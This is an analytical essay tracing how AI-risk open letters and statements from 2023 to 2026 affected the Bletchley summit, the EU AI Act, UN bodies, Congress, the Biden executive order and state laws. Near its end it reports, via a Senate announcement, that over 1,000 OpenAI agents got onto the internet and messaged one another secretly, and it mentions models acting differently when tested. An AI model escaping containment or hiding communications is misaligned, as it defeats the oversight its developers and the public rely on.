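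He did not propose a law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he had said in October, asking how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet understand. Jonathan Berry, his minister for AI, confirmed at the summit that the government planned no AI bill in the next session of Parliament. The warning had led, or helped lead, to a meeting and a new office but no binding limits. This would be expected if few voters treated the issue as a priority and large companies stood to lose from legislation.

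The promise of early access shows how little power a voluntary deal gave the government. TIME reported that officials announced it before working out what it meant. They then asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They settled for testing through a chat interface on the companies' computers, and the companies promised to keep no logs of the tests. Officials believed they had to keep the companies friendly or lose access altogether.

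### The quarrel over the agenda

Critics attacked the summit for the same reasons they had attacked the statements. After Sunak's Royal Society speech, experts told Computer Weekly (*Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*) that he still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm that AI was already doing. The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected to the narrow guest list and the gloomy focus. On the eve of the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaigners published a letter calling it a missed opportunity that shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

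The critics were right about the agenda. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs of the first day's discussions summarised four sessions on risk. One covered misuse of the most advanced models, one covered unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and one covered loss of control. The fourth covered bias, election interference and lost jobs together.

Officials had chosen this division openly. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out aims that included common safety measures for companies and joint research on evaluating models. The organisers explained that they did not want to play down bias, misinformation or automation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle those better. Clifford, who led the negotiations as Sunak's representative, argued just before the summit that governments needed to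 build the expertise to understand these systems, and hoped the event would speed this up.

This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the summit ignored present harms, since the OECD, the G7 and the European Union were all working on those. It does not address the complaint about the guest list, because a summit on loss of control could still have included more trade unionists and fewer executives. Those executives ran the companies whose products the institute would test.

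The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged afterwards that Sunak had been right to keep his aims narrow, and noted that nobody had been sure beforehand that there would be any concrete announcements. Four British academies, including the Royal Society, said in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that governments should deal with both the immediate effects of AI on people's lives and longer-term concerns about existential risk. Five years after the Lords committee had dismissed such concerns as out of touch with reality, Britain's leading scientific bodies were treating them as a normal subject for policy. The organisers of the statements on extinction risk could fairly claim some of the credit for that change, though ChatGPT also contributed to it.

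### Brussels asked for a summit first

On 17 April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament published a reply to the pause letter. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act. The twelve found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that AI needed far more political attention. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and President Biden to call a global summit, and promised to write rules for powerful general-purpose AI into the Act.

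The European politicians' letter asking von der Leyen and Biden to call a summit is about the clearest effect that any of the statements had in 2023, because the politicians said they were responding to one. Yet von der Leyen and Biden did not call a summit, and none of the accounts of Sunak's decision mentions the European request. The letter does show that the idea of a summit was circulating seven weeks before Britain announced its own, independently of the extinction statement.

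The promise about the Act is harder to assess. In June the Parliament added requirements for general-purpose systems, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. But national governments had included general-purpose AI in their own draft in December 2022, before the pause letter, so the members were at most speeding up or strengthening work that had already begun. ChatGPT's rapid spread had given them enough reason to do that.

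Later that year the negotiators added a further category, for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They defined it at first by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models had reached. The category covers the systems that the signatories were worried about. Little in von der Leyen's speech suggests that it prompted this addition. She had quoted the whole extinction statement to the Parliament on 13 September, in the middle of these negotiations, but mainly to introduce a proposal for an international scientific panel on AI. She described the Act as a model for the world and said the Parliament and governments should adopt it quickly, without asking them to change it.

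The Act's text provides better evidence. Its preamble describes the systemic risks lawmakers had in mind and credits "international approaches" with identifying the danger of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same ten words appear in the summit's Bletchley Declaration. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at such a clumsy phrase independently, so the match shows that the summit influenced the Act. It is the strongest evidence in the European record. The extinction statement could have contributed only if it had first influenced the summit's agenda, which is plausible but unproven.

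The preamble of a European law is also not binding. The binding articles require companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and these articles were almost dropped. In November 2023, less than three weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Parliament refused, and the articles survived. The three governments had just warned of catastrophic harm, but they were evidently willing to give up the law most likely to address it when they thought their own AI companies would suffer.

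### The United Nations

On 12 June 2023, less than two weeks after the extinction statement, UN secretary-general António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously. Guterres, like the headline writers, made the claim stronger, since the signatories had asked only for the risk of extinction to be a priority alongside nuclear war. He was introducing a policy paper on misinformation, which shows that people were citing the statement in discussions of other subjects.

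At the same event he welcomed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders had suggested such a body in May, a week before the statement, but no government has created one.

When the UK Government announced the summit, it also promised the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the briefing on 18 July, and the council passed no resolution. Guterres told the members that the creators of AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. One of the two invited experts, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the extinction statement and repeated its warning to the council.

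Guterres's more lasting project was an advisory body on AI, whose 39 members he named on 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech. He had announced in 2020, in a plan for cooperation on digital technology, that he intended to create such a body. The warnings of 2023 may have prompted him to finally do it, but ChatGPT may have as well.

In September 2024, UN advisers recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, and UN members endorsed both that month in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, but may not tell governments what to do. The assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026.

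By this point the UN process had little connection to the extinction statement. Governments that joined it wanted help with access to computing power, training and economic development at least as much as protection from superintelligence. Those from poorer countries had also resented being left out of meetings like Bletchley, which gave them a reason to want a UN forum regardless of what scientists had signed. Guterres seems to have quoted the warnings sincerely, but two years of bargaining among 193 countries turned his concern into something much more general.

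### What was left by 2026

Later summits moved away from Bletchley's purpose. At Seoul in May 2024, governments still discussed severe risks, companies from several continents signed safety commitments, and leaders agreed to form a network of safety institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The hosts of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, dropped safety from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

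Sunak said that Paris had felt like a slight change from the agenda he had set. He was "relatively relaxed" about each host choosing a different theme, and praised the Indians for concentrating on what AI could do for health, education and farming in poorer countries. RUSI expressed more concern in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which argued that Bletchley had been unusual because governments there took seriously the possibility that the leading companies might succeed in building AI as capable as people. It also argued that the summit series might no longer serve the purpose Britain had intended.

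The scientific report that Britain proposed at Bletchley has lasted better. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with the idea. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both 2023 statements, chairs the report. The role again gave a signatory a way to influence governments year after year, though as the world's most cited computer scientist, Bengio would have been a natural choice even if he hadn't signed.

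In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new remit was in one respect closer to the concerns of 2023, though *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) suggests in its headline a retreat from them. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The critics who had wanted Bletchley to spend more time on discrimination therefore lost more from the change than the people who had warned of catastrophe.

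The institute is now the most substantial result of the British episode. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million in government money, The New York Times reported, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. Its researchers had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they tested, and some were studying whether models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published its findings six days after the model was announced. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

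Other countries have copied the institute, but it has no power to regulate. Companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models, and the institute shares much of its work only with the companies and certain government agencies. The Labour government took office in 2024 promising a law for the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues noted a year later that it had not passed one.

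## Congress, the White House and the states

American politicians responded to AI with so many hearings, orders and bills that no single decision stands out as Sunak's summit does. But each action can be checked for whether it came after a statement, whether the politicians behind it cited one, and whether its provisions address the danger the statement named. Even an action that meets all three conditions might have happened without the statement.

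Congress had legislated on human extinction before the first of the four warnings. In December 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilization, including pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies. Two senators had introduced it that June, five months before ChatGPT's release. Hardly anyone outside Washington noticed, so the statements changed at most how openly members of Congress discussed the subject.

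### Two hearings, ten weeks apart

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology held hearings on AI on 16 May 2023, before the extinction statement, and on 25 July, after it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired both, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican at both, so the two hearings can be roughly compared.

In May, Blumenthal told the witnesses that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. He quoted Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Near the end of the hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman answered that they had been right to spend most of the time on current risks.

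Senator Hawley cited the pause letter at a hearing seven weeks after it came out, but in connection with dangers other than extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that he first listed the harms that worried him: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He then mentioned that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium, and asked the witnesses whether they were right.

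Nobody at the hearing defended the letter's demand for a pause. Altman thought that safety standards mattered more than "a calendar-clock pause". Blumenthal compared a halt to "sticking our head in the sand" while adversaries moved ahead, and Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were. The letter did get attention, since a senator was asking about it, but it had persuaded none of those who answered to stop training new models.

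The hearing would very likely have taken place without the letter. Hawley opened by saying that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Marcus said he had turned from technical writing to policy in mid-February, after Microsoft declined to withdraw its Bing chatbot. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, also addressed the senators directly, in a memorandum dated the day before the hearing that Blumenthal put on the record.

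By July, Blumenthal's language had changed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of his opening remarks, he spoke of "potentially even human extinction", an existential threat that many experts had mentioned, and machines that resist being switched off. He did not name the extinction statement in those remarks, but all three witnesses had signed it. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

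The choice of witnesses makes the comparison hard to interpret. Blumenthal said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced his fears, but it would have been alarming even if no one had published a statement. The subcommittee might have invited Bengio and Russell because the statement had made their views famous, though both were already leading figures in the field and Russell had warned about uncontrollable AI for years. Blumenthal also credited voters in Connecticut, who kept using the word "scary" and were fascinated by the idea of a machine out of control.

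Hawley changed much less. In July he named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and said his "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations control AI. The bill he and Blumenthal had introduced that summer would have stopped AI companies from using Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It addressed the complaints about social media made throughout both hearings and had little to do with extinction.

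Blumenthal's proposal to license high-risk AI came closer to the concern in the statement, but the idea wasn't new. In May, Senator Peter Welch had already compared AI to nuclear reactors, which require a licence to build, and Altman had called this "a great analogy".

Selected quotations can make Congress seem more preoccupied with extinction than it was. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), for instance, collects remarks about global security risks but notes that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up. A full count of how often members cited the letter or the statement would be more useful, but nobody appears to have published one. Searching the Congressional Record would not be enough, because it mainly covers what members say on the floor. The government prints hearings separately and slowly, and the transcripts of both 2023 hearings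 came out in 2024.

One member of Congress, Ted Lieu, signed the extinction statement in May 2023 out of a concern he already had. Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, had written in The New York Times that January that AI "freaks me out", and in April he had introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own.

### A forum on doomsday

The Senate discussed extinction most directly on 6 December 2023, at the eighth of nine private forums where senators could question experts. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had organised the series and called this forum "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio attended, as did the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff had warned about extinction for two decades. Sceptics also attended, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

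A Senate leader would probably not have chosen that title in 2021, which supports the organisers' claim that they made the subject respectable. But the other forums covered innovation, jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, so extinction got roughly its share of attention. The sessions were closed to the press, and Schumer published written statements but no full transcript, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded anyone.

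In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan based on the forums. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, but left legislation on severe risks to the Senate's committees. A month earlier another group of four senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, had proposed federal oversight of models that could help people use biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Congress did not turn either group's ideas into a general law on advanced AI.

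### What the White House asked for

President Biden's officials were working on AI before the extinction statement. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, they published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, mostly about discrimination and privacy. In early May 2023, after the pause letter and nearly four weeks before the extinction statement, Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman and other chief executives at the White House, and Biden joined briefly (CNN, 2023).

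On 1 June, two days after the extinction statement, Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists were very worried AI could "overtake human thinking". He said he had heard this worry at a meeting with eight AI scientists in the Oval Office. As with Sunak, his public remarks may have come from a private conversation rather than from the statement.

On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to have their models tested before release, to protect the model weights and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. In testing, they would give "significant attention" to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. Self-copying matters mainly to people who worry about losing control of AI, so its inclusion shows that someone involved took that danger seriously. But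 companies could attend to a risk without doing anything about it. Four days later, Blumenthal complained that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable".

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, went further. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national security. Companies training a sufficiently powerful model had to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's, and no publicly known model had reached it. For models trained mainly on biological data, which might help someone design a virus, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

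The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example describes the kind of AI that many signatories feared. However, the order does not use the words "extinction" or "existential" or mention any letter or statement. Most of its sections concern workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI.

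The order came after both 2023 statements and partly addressed the danger they described, but it cited neither. It required companies to report on powerful models but did not prohibit anyone from training them.

Officials' accounts of Biden's motives offer little evidence that the statement influenced him. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had been alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog and by software that clones voices. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David, and Reed said that if he hadn't been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed may have told the story because it was entertaining, but it suggests that many things could have pushed Biden in the same direction. The film reached cinemas on 12 July, only nine days before White House officials announced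 that they were developing an order, so it probably did not start that work.

Other people had more influence over the details. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped to draft the reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the Center for AI Safety. If the report is right, people worried about catastrophe shaped the order by supplying expertise to officials. The statement might have made officials more willing to ask for such help, but it can't explain details such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

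Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Republicans had promised this in their platform, where they called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation. The revocation undid most of whatever the statements had contributed to presidential policy. The AI Safety Institute that Biden's officials had set up survived, but Trump's commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

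### California and New York

The order's threshold lasted longer than the order. State legislators used the figure of 10²⁶ operations in three bills on advanced AI.

| Bill | What counted as a catastrophe | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes | Safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
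| SB 53, California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Safety plans, incident reports and no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |

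All three bills came well after the 2023 statements and address catastrophe directly, but they define it to include harms far smaller than extinction. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would qualify under SB 53, even if the AI involved had done what its user asked. The law also covers models that evade their developers' control, which is the signatories' main fear.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, did not rely on the extinction statement in either. In the findings of SB 1047, he wrote that future AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction. In the findings of SB 53, he cited a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. That report was more useful to Newsom as a justification than an open letter could be, because it came from his own advisers and recommended transparency, which the companies found easier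 to accept.

The Center for AI Safety had a more direct part in SB 1047, because its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of the bill's three sponsors. In California a sponsor is an outside group that helps to develop a bill and campaigns for it, which may include suggesting wording, finding witnesses and answering legislators' objections. Sponsorship is a separate channel of influence from the statement, and a more plausible one for a bill, because legislators can ask a lobbyist about details that a one-sentence statement doesn't address, such as what an audit should cover.

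The two channels are hard to separate completely. The statement made the Center for AI Safety famous, and a group whose warning has been on front pages can get meetings more easily than an unknown one. The statement also listed scientists a sponsor might recruit. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had all signed it, publicly supported SB 1047. To find out how much the fame mattered, researchers would need to read Wiener's correspondence with the sponsors and compare the group's access to legislators before and after May 2023.

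Signers of the extinction statement disagreed about SB 1047. Altman had signed the statement, but OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. Amodei had signed too, and wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The statement, which called for making extinction risk a global priority, was vague enough that people could sign it without agreeing on whether a company should have to be able to turn its model off.

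In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Shortly before the veto, he had asked an audience which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and said he couldn't "solve for everything". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them but does not let officials block a model. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, and in both states disclosure requirements survived more easily than powers to block models.

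The superintelligence statement came too late to cause either law's passage. Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks before the statement, and New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act in June. Hochul signed that act two months after the statement, but she had been negotiating over a bill that had already passed.

Washington has since tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Senate vote can't be credited only to concern about extinction, because senators also wanted to protect state laws on child safety, deepfakes and musicians' voices.

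### A bill that quotes the letters

The clearest citations of the statements in American legislation are in a bill about data centres. On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced what became S. 4214, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote several sentences of the pause letter, including its questions about propaganda, jobs and nonhuman minds and its demand for a six-month halt. They also quote the central demand of the superintelligence statement, but they leave out the extinction statement, although it was the one most directly about human survival.

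The omission makes sense given what he wanted. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement support a moratorium because they ask governments to stop some AI development, while the extinction statement asks only that reducing the risk be a priority. Specific demands may attract less agreement than vague ones, but they are more useful to someone writing a bill.

Extinction is a small part of Sanders' argument. He listed ten people to show that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophe. Most of the entries concern automation and lost jobs, and one only describes an enormous data centre that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out is the only entry that explicitly mentions human extinction.

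The bill's demands are just as mixed. Work on large AI data centres would have to stop until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". Those laws would also have to share AI companies' wealth, prevent higher electricity bills, protect the climate and create union jobs. The bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which might discourage developers from moving abroad. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the proposal "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

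S. 4214 quoted the letters and adopted some of what they called for. It included a government moratorium, which the pause letter had called for almost exactly three years earlier. Most likely, Sanders already distrusted the technology billionaires and found respectable support in the letters for stopping them, which would still be an effect of a kind.

### A ban announced five days too early

Sanders announced his next bill, a ban on superintelligence, before the September 2026 warnings. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September, when Jacob Coxon still worked at Anthropic, and unveiled it on 23 September, fifteen days after Coxon resigned. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the announcement on 3 September and called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright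 ban.

According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), Sanders had already written to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on 10 August, asking them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development, and warning that senators would act if they did not.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* includes no letter or joint statement among Sanders' reasons for the ban. It begins with the summer's security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the announcement, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent one another secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The announcement also cites the companies' promises to stop development if they could not operate their technology safely. Casar added that it had taken only four years to get from the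 first version of ChatGPT to models that nobody could properly control.

On this evidence, the incidents were the immediate cause. Sanders may have taken the idea of a prohibition from the superintelligence statement, which he had quoted in March. His bill goes further than the statement because he and Casar want a permanent prohibition, whereas the signatories set conditions for ending theirs.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines the banned technology more broadly than the superintelligence statement does. The statement is about AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar also include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this would cover what most researchers call artificial general intelligence, and companies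 could argue for years over whether existing models already qualify. A second test, closer to the extinction warnings, covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity".

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, and companies would have to pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the text unveiled on 23 September would also ban systems with what the sponsors call precursors of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or help design weapons. Of the American proposals, this one most directly addresses the danger that the signatories named.

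The September warnings could still have won the bill support. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it at its launch. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Coxon's resignation may have made it easier for employees to speak publicly, the effect the organisers of the earlier statements had hoped for. But 1,171 employees had already signed a joint statement in July, so some were willing to speak before he resigned.

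Concern about superintelligence did not guarantee support for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Fortune wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The same summer's incidents also led to a much milder bill. On 3 September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes an earlier, tougher bill from Hawley, a Republican, that would require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse. In 2023 Hawley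 had doubted that a new agency would help and preferred lawsuits. He introduced the testing bill on 29 September 2025, about three weeks before the superintelligence statement, so that statement didn't change his mind.

### Trump and the "hoax"

The September warnings reached the White House. By 11 September, three days after Coxon's post, Trump had said he had no concerns about extinction from AI (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). His priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Two days later, Trump attacked the critics again after Amodei urged companies to slow down (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces*, 2026).

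On 14 September Trump described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" and blamed Democrats for stoking panic. In a phone call to a conference of technology investors, he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". He wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start. He had now begun to treat the warnings as a personal attack, in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation.

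The warnings affected what the president said, though not in a way that Coxon would have wanted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already been blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, so Trump had a ready-made explanation for why scientists were alarmed. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. He also said he would rather call the technology "superintelligence", the campaigners' word for what they wanted to prohibit, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Whoever won the race for it, he said, would win everything.

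If his supporters follow him, a subject that had not divided the parties in 2023 may become harder for Republicans to raise. Some Republicans have ignored him so far. Steve Bannon attended an AI conference that September along with Sanders, and Lawler's name is on the bill about rogue agents.

Democrats responded to the same events by competing to look serious. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, Newsom, who like Moore is a possible presidential candidate, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. This was the quickest concrete action by an American government after the warnings. But the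 law already existed, and Newsom also had the incidents, the polls and an election season to consider.

### Three proposals in December

By early December members of Congress had introduced three more substantial proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models and let states keep stricter laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has a single Republican backer.

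Some of these regulatory ideas were already circulating. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a separate draft that opens with rules for advanced AI. The draft defines catastrophic risk, reportable safety incidents and independent organisations to verify what companies do. These ideas are closer to the laws of California and New York than to any signed statement.

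The three proposals followed both the September warnings and the summer's incidents, so it is hard to tell from their timing which prompted them. Their provisions offer better clues. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which closely matches what happened to the companies that AI agents broke into. It would also place government evaluators inside the laboratories, and a person could support either measure without believing that AI might cause extinction.

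Another of its provisions does reflect the signatories' concerns, by letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. In May 2023 Blumenthal and Booker had dismissed a six-month pause as dangerous or impossible, but a draft with this power now had some support from both parties. Most of the draft's measures, however, would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028. Coxon fears that AI may have killed everyone by the end of the decade, about a year and a half later.

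## Could the surge after ChatGPT explain the changes?

Most of the changes people credit to the 2023 statements happened within a year of ChatGPT's launch. If the surge of interest in AI would have produced them anyway, the statements achieved little. Whether it would have depends on how large the surge was and whether it could have turned people's attention to extinction without the statements.

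### How large it was

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT became the world's fastest-growing app. When Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 Americans in late January 2023, about two months after the launch, 60 percent had heard of products like it. Searches for artificial intelligence grew more slowly, doubling between 2020 and 2025 according to Google data cited in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024). This figure probably understates the surge, since someone curious about ChatGPT would search for its name.

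The number of people posting about AI on Twitter each week was steady until around December 2022 and then climbed quickly, according to *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023). Much of the new discussion was unrelated to danger. The words that best distinguished posts after ChatGPT's launch from earlier ones included the cryptocurrency terms "memecoins" and "binance", and users were mostly positive about the new tools.

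Politicians also talked more about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the world's legislatures in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74 percent. In the US Congress, the number of proposed AI bills rose from 88 to 181. In the following year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* gives a lower figure for 2023, 1,557 mentions, and 1,889 for 2024, across 75 countries. That is a rise of 21 percent. The counts from the two editions can't be combined, because comparing 2,175 with 1,889 would wrongly suggest that legislators lost interest in 2024.

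That rise in 2024 supports the ChatGPT explanation, because none of the four warnings came out that year. American states also went from 49 AI laws to 131, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). Legislators' interest evidently kept growing without a new statement. But annual totals can't show what happened within 2023, the year of GPT-4, both statements and the Bletchley summit.

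### The jump in general worry

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
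| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, its only large jump. Pew took the 2022 reading by the end of December, at most about a month after ChatGPT's launch, and published the 2023 reading late the following August. Nearly all of ChatGPT's spread therefore happened between the two readings, as did GPT-4's release, Hinton's departure from Google and both 2023 statements, so the series can't separate their effects.

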